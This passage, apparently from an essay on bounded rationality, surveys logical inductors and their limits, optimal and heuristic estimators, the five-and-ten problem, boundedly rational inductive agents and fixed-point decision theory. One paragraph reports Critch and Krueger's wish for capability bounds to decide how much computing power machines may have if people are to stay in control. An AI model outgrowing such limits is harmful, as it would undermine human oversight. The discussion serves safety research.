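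Once the deductive process has listed a theorem, the published algorithm does limit how long the theorem's price can stay low. Suppose the trader in position 20 on TradingFirm's list has already joined the firm. On the m-th day after the theorem appears, it buys 2^m × (1 − p) shares at price p. It takes no risk, since the theorem is true in every plausible world. The limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, with k = 20 and b = 1, caps its total gain at about $6.3 million. But at a price of 0.9 or less, it would gain at least 2^m/100 dollars that day, which is over $10 million once m reaches 30. So the price must be above 0.9 from the 30th day on.

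Position 20 is a generous assumption, however. A trader with a particular theorem in its code might be 200 binary digits long. There are more than 10^60 programs of that length or shorter, so if the list starts with the shortest programs, this trader may not join until after day 10^60. TradingFirm could instead admit every program of up to n binary digits on day n, with suitably small weights. The trader would then join on day 200, but the firm would have to run more than 10^60 programs that day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect every logical inductor to face some trade-off between running time and speed of learning, but leave measuring it to others.

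### A million days of nonsense

These limits come from the algorithm. The logical induction criterion itself guarantees nothing about any particular day. If we replace a logical inductor's first million price lists with anything we like, such as a price of 0 for every sentence, it is still a logical inductor.

To see why, suppose some trader exploits the altered market. We can then build a trader that exploits the original one. Its code contains the altered prices for the first million days. From day 1,000,001 on, it works out what the first trader would order after seeing those altered prices, and places the same orders. Both traders now make identical trades at identical prices, so their net worths differ only by what happened in the first million days, which is a fixed amount. If the first trader's losses have a limit and its gains have none, the same is true of the second. But nobody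 can exploit the original market, so nobody can exploit the altered one. (The table of old prices makes the new trader's program longer, but its size is fixed, so the trader still runs in polynomial time.)

A century-long record of a machine's credences therefore couldn't show that the machine is a logical inductor, or that it isn't. The machine might give Goldbach's conjecture and its negation a credence of 0.99 each, every day of that century, and still be a logical inductor if it eventually stops doing so.

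One remedy would be to add a numerical limit to the definition, for example by requiring that the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars never gains more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. A long enough run of nonsense would then break the rule. But whether a reasoner counts as rational would depend on the order in which the traders are listed, and no order is obviously right.

### No way to ask about Goldbach's conjecture

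The owner of a logical inductor can't direct its computation toward a particular question, as a mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture would work on statements that might imply or refute it. Each day the algorithm runs every trader that has joined so far and finds prices for all the sentences they trade, whether or not these have anything to do with prime numbers. To get a better price for Goldbach's conjecture, the owner can only let the whole market run for more days.

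Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the main problems they leave open. In Hay and colleagues' terms, the algorithm does no metareasoning. It does not estimate the value of a computation or decide when to stop working on a question.

"Logical Induction" does suggest how a logical inductor might help a system that allocates its own effort. The system could use a partly trained inductor to estimate which mathematical facts are probably related to Goldbach's conjecture, and how. Suppose the inductor gives the conjecture a price of 0.90 and some lemma a price of 6/7. Its prices also imply a credence in the conjecture of 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.60 if it is false. Another lemma would leave the credence at 0.90 either way. If the two lemmas take about the same effort, the system should work on the first. Occasionally it might decide that the best use of its time is to train the inductor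 further.

Garrabrant and colleagues call these ideas purely speculative, and the results above suggest two difficulties. The system would have to rely on prices from a particular day, but the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day's prices. It would also need to judge how much another day of training would improve those prices, and there is no general timetable for that improvement.

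### A floor but no ceiling

Andrew Critch, who helped write the 2016 paper, and David Krueger assess these gaps directly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They credit logical inductors with calibrated predictions about other programs, accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, and trust in their later beliefs. But they say the theory provides no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do, and no effective estimates of how much computation it will need for a given task. They add that nobody yet has a satisfactory axiomatic theory of rational thinking under computational limits.

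The criterion sets no upper bounds on how good a reasoner can be because it only requires that efficient traders can't exploit the reasoner. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after we change any finite number of its price lists, so it may have very accurate prices for a million hard theorems on its first day. If we know only that a machine is a logical inductor, we therefore can't name a single theorem that it will fail to predict.

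Critch and Krueger want upper bounds for practical reasons. For example, one could use them to decide how much computing power the machines in a group of people and machines may have if the people are to stay in control. They also point out that a working theory would make some machine learning experiments unnecessary, because researchers could predict the outcome. Logical induction is far from being such a theory. An engineer can't use it to predict whether doubling a machine's speed would improve its answers by next week.

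In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues conceded that their algorithm was impractical, but argued that people should compare it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction instead of with methods meant for use. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, yet its method of combining experts is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that a market of small traders will become a similar method for reasoning about logical facts. They also think economists and game theorists could already use logical inductors in place of the logically omniscient agents in their models.

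This is a fair defence of the theory as an ideal, but the analogy is weaker as a forecast. If we shorten Solomonoff's list of experts to a hundred, a computer can easily take the weighted average of their predictions, and the guarantee still holds for those hundred. With only a hundred traders, the computer still has to find prices that leave their combined orders almost nothing to gain. That search can be hard even with one trader, if it trades enough sentences.

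Garrabrant and colleagues propose an experiment to find out how serious this is, but leave it to others to run. The experimenter would choose a narrow field and a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time, then search for approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. If the prices came to follow logical patterns, the recipe would have some practical value.

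### Weaker traders and stronger demands

Weaker traders make the inductor's task easier, but each version of the criterion still needs an inductor somewhat slower than its own traders. If the traders have only n² steps and a market computes its prices well within n² steps, a trader can use the same trick as before, running the market's program and betting on the sentence about its price. The published algorithm is much slower than this argument requires.

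Some researchers have debated online whether the criterion requires the right thing. One puzzle concerns the prices a logical inductor approaches if it runs forever. These prices are coherent, and every theorem's price is $1, but a market that used them from the first day would not be a logical inductor.

On day n, a trader can sell n shares, at $1 each, of a theorem that the deductive process hasn't listed yet, such as an equation too long to fit into a proof of n characters. If the theorem is true, the trader owes n dollars and breaks even. But the theorem is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader is n dollars ahead. The trader therefore exploits the market under the definition, even though it never actually makes any money. A logical inductor avoids this by keeping its price slightly below $1 until the deductive process lists the theorem.

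One participant in the debate described a relaxed criterion that accepts the final prices. However, someone who knows in advance what a particular deductive process will list could write the answers into her market's program, and the market would meet this criterion without learning anything. He therefore suggested requiring the method that sets the prices to meet the criterion for every deductive process. An unpublished proof, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, reportedly shows that the strict and relaxed criteria then accept the same methods.

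The suggestion is sensible, since logical induction is interesting because it works for any source of theorems. The published algorithm already satisfies the stronger demand, because it takes the deductive process as an input. But the demand adds no time limit, so a method could still set every price to 0 for the first million days, whatever list of theorems it received.

### Estimates within a time limit

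Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, hold the reasoner to the same kind of time limit as its rivals. They consider a function f whose value may be hard to compute, and a probability distribution over questions x of each size k. An estimator P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

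where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) is an error that vanishes as k grows.

For example, let x be the product of two large random primes, and let f(x) be 1 if both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. About half of all primes leave a remainder of 3 and half leave a remainder of 1, so an estimator could always answer 1/4, with an average squared error of 0.1875. A better estimator divides x itself by 4. The remainder is 1 if the two primes have equal remainders and 3 if they differ, so the estimator can answer 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second, which reduces the error to 0.125. If no fast method does noticeably better, this estimator is optimal.

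An optimal estimator's errors have no pattern that a fast program could detect. If some quickly computable S(x) were correlated with the error P(x) − f(x), we could subtract a small multiple of S from P and get a better estimator. The errors of the constant answer 1/4 do have such a pattern, since it is too low on average when the product's remainder is 1 and always too high when it is 3. Kosoy and Appel use this property of optimal estimators to derive approximate versions of the laws of probability, including the rule that the estimates for two functions add up to the estimate for their sum.

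The estimator can be as fast as its rivals here because the questions don't depend on its answers, so none of them can be about its own output. Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist if the program may use a short string of advice for each size of question, but their proof doesn't show how to find the advice. An ordinary program without advice is enough when we can generate random questions together with their answers, as in the example, where we can choose the primes first and then multiply them.

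Their definition is of little use for a single question such as Goldbach's conjecture, because it is based on an estimator's average performance over many questions. The guarantee also improves only as the questions get larger, so it gives no numerical bound for questions of a particular size.

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, do address single questions. They define a heuristic estimator as an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments π, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). Arguments here can be weaker than proofs, and new ones can overturn the estimate. When nothing is known about how two quantities are related, the default is to treat them as independent:

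E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y]

An estimator is given a 600-digit product of two primes and estimates the probability that both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. With no argument about how the remainders are related, its estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If it is then given the rule relating the primes' remainders to the product's, the estimate changes to 1/2 if the product's remainder is 1, or to 0 if it is 3. The estimator only has to process the arguments it receives, so its work depends on their length and not on how hard the number is to factor.

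Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties a good heuristic estimator should have. For instance, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and if an argument proves that Y is at least 0, the estimate for Y shouldn't be negative. They knew of no algorithm with all the properties. Their main open problem is whether any algorithm can accept the intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. There was a similar danger for the reasoners whose credences someone could raise or lower by choosing which true implications to prove.

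Later work has made the problem more precise without solving it. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, which is close to the property Kosoy and Appel prove for theirs. Christiano and colleagues also tried requiring errors to average zero over a distribution of problems, but found obstacles in two test cases.

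In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Neyman proposed a conjecture about circuits that turn 3n binary digits into 3n binary digits and can also be run backwards. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should turn roughly 1,000 of them into outputs that also end in ten zeros. If a circuit does this to none of them, that is far too unlikely to be chance, so the circuit's structure presumably explains it. The conjecture is that a fast program can check such explanations. The program would accept some reasonably short explanation for every circuit of this kind, but no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The conjecture limits only the explanation's length and the time it takes to check, so even if it is true, finding the explanation could take far longer.

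## Can the same approach tell a limited reasoner what to do?

A logical inductor has credences about everything its language can express, including what the agent using it will do and gain. The obvious way to turn these credences into choices is to estimate the utility of each option and take the option with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent that chooses this way may take $5 over $10 every day, forever.

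### An agent that never takes the ten

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes either $5 or $10 each day, and its utility is that amount divided by 10. Its logical inductor gives the expected utility if the agent takes $5 and if it takes $10, and the agent chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

Traders bet on these figures through conditional contracts. A contract about the ten counts only if the agent takes the ten. Otherwise the market cancels it and everyone gets their money back.

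Garrabrant considers a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader bets that the five is worth 0.5 and that the ten is worth nothing, so the agent takes the five. The first bet is accurate, and the market cancels the second because the agent didn't take the ten. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may know that the ten is worth 1, but they are too poor to move the price. They can't get richer by betting on the ten either, because the market cancels their bets too.

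In the published algorithm, a trader's starting weight depends on its position in TradingFirm's list. Whether the agent ends up with $5 or $10 a day can therefore depend on the order in which someone listed the traders.

The logical induction criterion doesn't prevent this, because a conditional credence is a ratio. Suppose the agent's credence that it will take the ten is 0.001, and its credence that it will take the ten and gain a utility of 1 is either 0.001 or 0. The agent will take the five, so both figures are within 0.001 of the truth and no trader can gain much by correcting them. But dividing by 0.001 gives a credence of either 1 or 0 that it gains a utility of 1 given that it takes the ten, and the agent's choice depends on which.

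A company could have the same problem if it let employees bet on next year's profits under each of two candidates for manager, then hired the candidate with the better forecast. A rich employee could bet that profits would collapse under the candidate he disliked. The company would then hire the other candidate and refund his bet.

### What would follow if I did what I won't do?

Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for questions about what would follow if something impossible were true. If the agent's code and prices lead it to take the five, it faces such a question when it considers what it would get by taking the ten. The navigation program faced the same kind of question about the coast road.

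*5-and-10*, a wiki article last edited in 2026, presents the problem as bad reasoning. An agent knows that it always takes the larger sum. It supposes that it will take the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and therefore takes the $5.

Agents that search for proofs instead of using credences can make a similar mistake. If such an agent proves that it will take the five, it can also prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing", because a false statement implies anything. One remedy, the chicken rule, has the agent take any option it proves it won't take. As long as its proofs are sound, it can then never prove that it won't take an option.

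In the discussion below Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat points out that ideas about proof can also repair the logical inductor in this example. The inductor must give proven statements a credence of exactly 1 and keep its prices logically consistent each day. Since the agent can prove that taking the ten yields a utility of 1, no trader can then push the conditional estimate down to 0. But Eisenstat sees the example only as an illustration. The problem matters most when an agent can't prove what its options will yield and has to generalise from experience, because an agent that never takes the ten has no experience of taking it.

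### Forcing the agent to experiment

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every option now and then. Garrabrant adds a rule that if the agent's credence that it will take an option falls below some small number ε, such as 0.01, it takes that option. "I will take the ten" then works much like "this sentence's price is below 0.01". A logical inductor's price for such a sentence approaches 0.01. It falls just below 0.01 on about one day in a hundred, which makes the sentence true, but no efficient trader can reliably predict which days. On those days, the trader who bet that the ten was worthless loses money. The agent learns to take the ten, and in the long run it takes the five on only about 1% of days.

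As a gentler remedy, one participant in the discussion suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the credence in each option above ε. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't cost the rich trader anything, because its contracts about the ten remain void until the agent actually takes the ten.

Experiments can be harmful. With an ε of 0.001, an agent that makes a million similar decisions takes each bad option about 1,000 times, which is disastrous if one of those options is driving off a bridge.

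Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that taking an option as an experiment differs from taking it because it looks best. The two may take different amounts of time, and one may be easier for others to predict. For example, an agent might play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. Both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the agent's experiments with defection, so it cooperates on those days and the agent gains by defecting. The agent learns to defect and the opponent learns to expect this, so both end up defecting. Because each experiment was independent of the opponent's move, the agent never learns that its general habits affect what the opponent does.

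Garrabrant also gives a calculation in which the agent receives the $5 or $10 it chooses, plus $100 times its credence that it will take the $5. If it nearly always takes the $5, it gets close to $105 a day. If it nearly always takes the $10, it gets little more than $10. But its credence is already fixed on any given day, so experimenting with the $10 always brings $5 more than taking the $5 would have, and the agent converges on the $10 and misses most of the money.

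This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the chooser will leave behind a smaller, visible sum. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both sums. Those who would take both, because the box is already full or empty, needn't accept that taking the ten is a mistake here.

Garrabrant's second obstacle involves a secret, a random binary digit that the agent learns but a powerful predictor doesn't know. The agent gets an extra $100 if the digit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 if the digit had been 0.

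| Policy | Digit is 1 | Digit is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the ten on 1 and the five on 0 | $110 | $5 | $57.50 |

The agent ends up with the first policy. If it sees a 0, taking the five just costs it $5, and if it sees a 1, it can't affect what it would have done on a 0. Poker players face this problem whenever they play a weak hand to avoid revealing what they do with a strong one. Before learning the digit, the agent would want to commit to the second policy, so it would prefer to be a different kind of agent.

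A Bayesian agent can solve this by choosing a whole policy using the credences it had before it saw the digit. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same with logical facts, because a logical inductor has no comparable original credences to go back to.

### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the counterpossible question by defining a reward only for the option that the agent takes. In their theory, an agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In round t it sees a finite list of options, takes one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1.

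With each choice, the agent also estimates the reward it will receive, e_t. It draws on a set of hypotheses, which might contain every method that runs within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis h recommends an option and promises a reward h_t.

The theory makes two demands on the agent. One is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

[(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T must approach 0 or stay below it as T grows

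The other demand concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent rejects h in round t if h_t > e_t. It may do this forever only if it has evidence against h, which it gets from tests. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that h recommends, and the set of these rounds is the test set for h. The tests give h a record:

record of h = sum of (r_t − h_t) over all its tests so far

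The agent covers h if it rejects h only finitely many times, or if h's record at the rounds when the agent rejects it falls towards minus infinity. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) is an agent that doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, but it overestimates unless its rewards average 1. Always estimating 0 prevents overestimation, but the agent then rejects every hypothesis that promises more than 0, even when following the hypothesis would yield the promised reward.

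Together they solve the five-and-ten problem. Consider a hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises a utility of 1. An agent that keeps taking the five and estimating 0.5 rejects this hypothesis every day, so it has to test the hypothesis. Each test yields exactly the promised 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and from some day on the agent's estimate is 1. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, so it takes the ten on all but a vanishing fraction of days. No hypothesis can bet against the ten as the rich trader did, because a hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends.

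Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can choose badly if it ignores promises and simply follows the methods that have brought the highest rewards, because it may have tested different methods on different problems. For example, an agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds, and receives the number it picks. One method always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first method only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the agent follows the worse method. If methods make promises, the first can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. It keeps its promises whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can't go on rejecting it.

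### The digit bet, solved

Oesterheld and colleagues turn the bet on a remote digit of pi into a sequence. In round t the agent can take the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, which pays 0 or 1, or a sure payment x_t. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent and half of them are ones, it should take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure payment when it is above. The theory leads to this answer in four steps:

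1. The ban on overestimation does almost nothing alone. An agent could take the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1.
2. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x_t. Its record is 0 on any tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least x_t from some round on, and its average reward must keep up with the average of x_t. But it might still take the sure payment every time, even when that is only 0.1.
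3. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its choice of when to test has nothing to do with how they turn out. The tests then pay 1/2 on average and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. So the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and for every other promise below 1/2.
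4. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t, give or take an error that vanishes, and its average reward must match. An agent that can't predict the digits can earn that much only by choosing correctly in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

If the sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, an agent that always takes it averages 0.45, and one that always takes the digit averages 0.5. A BRIA's average approaches 0.55, because it learns to take the sure payment when it is 0.6 and the digit when it is 0.3. If every sure payment is 0.6, a BRIA learns to take it, which seemed the right choice from the start.

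The theory also gives the right answer for digits that are easy to compute. If some hypothesis has time to compute every digit, it can recommend the better option each time and promise exactly what that option pays. The agent then has to do as well as this hypothesis, which averages 0.8 if half the digits are ones and the sure payment is always 0.6. A BRIA therefore learns to behave like the procedure an engineer wanted, which computes the tenth digit but doesn't attempt the 10^100th. The argument doesn't assign a credence of 1/2 to any particular digit, so it doesn't conflict with the laws of probability.

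### An offer that pays only if you decline it

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and a box that contains 1 only if the agent's program declines the box. This offer led a logically omniscient agent into a contradiction. A BRIA that faces the offer repeatedly avoids the contradiction.

One hypothesis recommends taking the 1/2 and predicts a reward of 1/2. The prediction is always correct, so the agent's average reward must be at least 1/2. The box is empty whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can reach that average only by taking the 1/2 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

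Another hypothesis recommends the box and promises 1. The agent has to keep testing it because it promises more than 1/2 in every round, but the tests can become rarer and rarer. If the agent tests it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs 20 tests in a million rounds and gives up 10 units of reward in total. The hypothesis's record falls by 1 with each test, which justifies rejecting the hypothesis the rest of the time.

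This is a clear improvement on an agent that experiments with a fixed frequency ε, but the experiments are still dangerous. The agent must also test a hypothesis that recommends driving off a bridge and promises a reward of 1, and the first test in a real car would make further tests impossible.

An observer could object that the box is full every time the agent declines it, so the agent keeps giving up half a unit. Many theories of learning measure performance by this shortfall, called regret, and require the average regret to approach 0. No deterministic agent can achieve this here, because the box is full if the agent declines it and empty if the agent takes it. Either way, the other option would have paid 1/2 more.

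An agent with a source of randomness that the environment can't predict can keep its regret low, and Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents nearly always have one in practice. They still object to making rationality depend on having one, and they show that minimising regret can lead to lower rewards. In their example, p is the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because the second would have given 1. An agent that always takes the second gets only 1/4 but has no regret, because both options then give the same reward.

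### What a BRIA is bound to earn

The arguments about the sure payments are cases of a general theorem. If in every round the agent can quickly compute a value L_t and identify an option that pays at least that much, then a BRIA for all hypotheses within the time limit earns at least the average of L_t in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to protection against Dutch books, since an agent that can always take a guaranteed amount won't keep ending up with less.

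The theorem also covers the standard version of Newcomb's problem, where BRIAs learn to take only the closed box. A hypothesis that recommends this and promises the large sum is right, provided the predictor foresees the agent's tests as well as its ordinary choices. In Garrabrant's version, the prediction is a credence that can't take the tests into account in advance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the large sum.

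A second theorem covers real lotteries, where an option's payoffs are independent random draws. If a BRIA can quickly compute the averages of these draws, it earns at least those averages in the long run, with probability 1. So it values a lottery at its expected reward, although expected utility isn't part of the definition of a BRIA.

The digits of pi aren't random, so the digit bet needs a third theorem, which covers sequences that merely look random to a limited reasoner. Oesterheld and colleagues count a sequence of payoffs as random if no method within a given time limit can select, in advance, infinitely many rounds whose average payoff is above or below the expected value. A BRIA earns at least the expected average from such an option too. The payoffs have to look random to the agent itself, which is slightly more powerful than its hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test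 them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a second definition, which counts a sequence as random if no quick betting strategy can win unlimited money on it. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi satisfy either definition, so the solution to the digit bet depends on assuming that they do.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by describing one. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0. In every round, the hypotheses take part in an auction:

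1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and the winning bid becomes its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis in the auction gets a small allowance. In round n, the i-th hypothesis might get 1/(n·i²), starting once n is greater than i.

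The agent can't overestimate for long, because any overestimate is deducted from the winner's account. No account can go below 0, so the total of all overestimates, minus any underestimates, can't exceed the total allowance. With the allowance in step 4, that total is less than 24 units over a million rounds.

The auction also ensures coverage. A rejected hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it must have lacked the money to bid that much. Each hypothesis receives an allowance whose total grows without limit over time. One that still lacks money after many rounds must have lost its allowance in tests, so its record must have fallen without limit.

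The auction takes far less computation than MarketMaker's search for prices, because it only requires finding the largest of a finite list of bids. If the hypotheses can use a number of steps proportional to t² in round t, the agent can run in t² steps multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as we like. The factor is necessary because the agent has to keep admitting new hypotheses, some slower than the earlier ones.

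An agent without the extra factor would be vulnerable to a hypothesis that runs the agent's own program. Whenever the agent has at least two options and estimates a reward below 1, this hypothesis recommends an option the agent won't take and promises a reward of 1. The agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it, so the agent isn't a BRIA.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, and convergence can be very slow. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first nine hypotheses recommend the five and promise 0.5, and only the tenth recommends the ten. The tenth can't win an auction until its total allowance exceeds 0.5. With the allowance above, this takes about 5 × 10^22 rounds, which at one decision a second is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. The order of the hypotheses still matters, as the order of Garrabrant's traders did, but here it only delays the right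 choice.

A larger allowance of 1/(√n·i²) reduces the wait to about 800 rounds, but the agent could then overestimate by more than 3,000 units over a million rounds, instead of 24 units. Both allowances satisfy the theory, which gives no reason to prefer one.

### Two agents that learn to play each other

A game is a decision problem in which the environment contains another agent. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two BRIAs play this game repeatedly, and each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round.

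Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result that a wide range of outcomes is possible. Each player has a security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself by always making the same move. In this game, always defecting guarantees 0.2. Two BRIAs always earn at least their security levels in the long run. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than that, there are two BRIAs whose behaviour comes as close to it as we like. Permanent cooperation is one such pattern. Two standard kinds of learner, those that minimise regret and those that respond to how often the opponent has made each move, end up defecting instead.

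The proof depends on when the agents run their tests. Both agents might estimate a reward of 0.7 and cooperate in 95% of rounds without testing anything. In the other rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than 0.7, while the other makes whichever move is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.9 is therefore tested only when the opponent also defects. Each test earns 0.2 instead of 0.9, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.7.

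Unlike Neyman's automata, these agents aren't short of memory and don't care about future rounds. They cooperate because defection has a bad record, which results from the two agents coordinating their tests. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but it doesn't establish what two separately designed BRIAs would do. It also allows a pair that cooperates in 1% of rounds and defects in the rest, for an average payoff of 0.206 each.

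Rock-paper-scissors shows how weak the guarantee can be. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the security level is 0, since any fixed move can lose every time. The theorem then allows a BRIA to lose about 99% of rounds by playing scissors against rock. The agent can forever reject a hypothesis that recommends paper and promises 0.5 if the tests happen to fall in rounds when the opponent plays scissors, because the criterion doesn't require the tests to be representative. Testing at random times that the opponent couldn't predict would solve this particular problem, but it would bring back the reliance on randomness that Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to avoid. They leave open whether the frequencies of BRIAs' moves settle into the equilibria that game theorists usually study.

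Even without an opponent, an agent that considers only the current round can do badly. For example, it might have a choice between earning 0.5 a day and giving up one day's reward to repair a tool, then earning 1 on every later day. The repair earns nothing that day, so a hypothesis that recommends it can't promise more than 0 and keep the promise. That promise never exceeds the agent's estimate, so the agent need never follow the recommendation. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an auction in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions could deal with such cases, but they don't develop the idea. Their theory also ignores how much computation the agent uses within the time limit, so it can't be used to decide when the agent should stop thinking.

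### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

Another line of work, fixed-point decision theory, grew out of the work on logical inductors and treats every action as an effect of the agent's beliefs. For example, a speaker who is sure she will stay calm may stay calm because she is sure of it. Parts of the world, such as the agent's own motors, respond to its credences, and the agent has no separate list of options.

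The agent starts with a function b that takes any set of credences p and returns the credences that would be accurate if the agent held p. It then has to meet two conditions:

b(p) = p, and p has the highest expected utility of all the credences that satisfy this

The first condition rules out beliefs that refute themselves, and the second lets the agent choose among beliefs that make themselves true. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose a robot's hand takes the ten if the robot's credence that it will do so is above 1/2, and the five otherwise. Credences of 1 and 0 both make themselves true, and the robot chooses 1 because taking the ten is worth more.

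This works if the agent already knows how its hand responds. If it has to learn, the five-and-ten problem returns. Suppose the agent uses a weighted average of two candidates for b. One is correct, and the other always returns half the credence in the ten it receives. If the false candidate has more than two thirds of the weight, the only credence the average returns unchanged is 0. The agent then takes the five every day. Both candidates predict this, so observations never shift weight between them.

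Learning works better if the hand exaggerates the agent's credence, for example by taking the ten 95% of the time when the credence is 0.9. Any candidate that pushes the credence higher is then rewarded when the outcomes are observed, so the credence can rise to 1. But the same kind of exaggeration may also occur in the world and push credences in a harmful direction. If a forecast of bank failures frightens depositors into causing slightly more failures than predicted, an honest forecaster will keep raising the forecast.

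Others have recently proposed that an agent that always takes the five should count as preferring the five, since its behaviour fits that preference perfectly. This may help an onlooker predict the agent, but it doesn't help a designer who gave the agent a utility function that ranks the ten higher and wants to know why it takes the five.

*an informal definition of goals for embedded agents* takes a related approach, defining goals as events that the agent considers likely, but only if it acts to bring them about. Getting to work by nine is a commuter's goal in this sense because she expects to arrive by then, but only if she gets up. But if we read the definition purely in terms of probabilities, being tired in the evening may also be her goal. One commenter on *a case for llms as self predictors*, which applies this way of thinking to language models, doubts that treating actions as predictions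 avoids the difficulties known from reinforcement learning. The commenter suspects that these difficulties come from more basic constraints on agent design.
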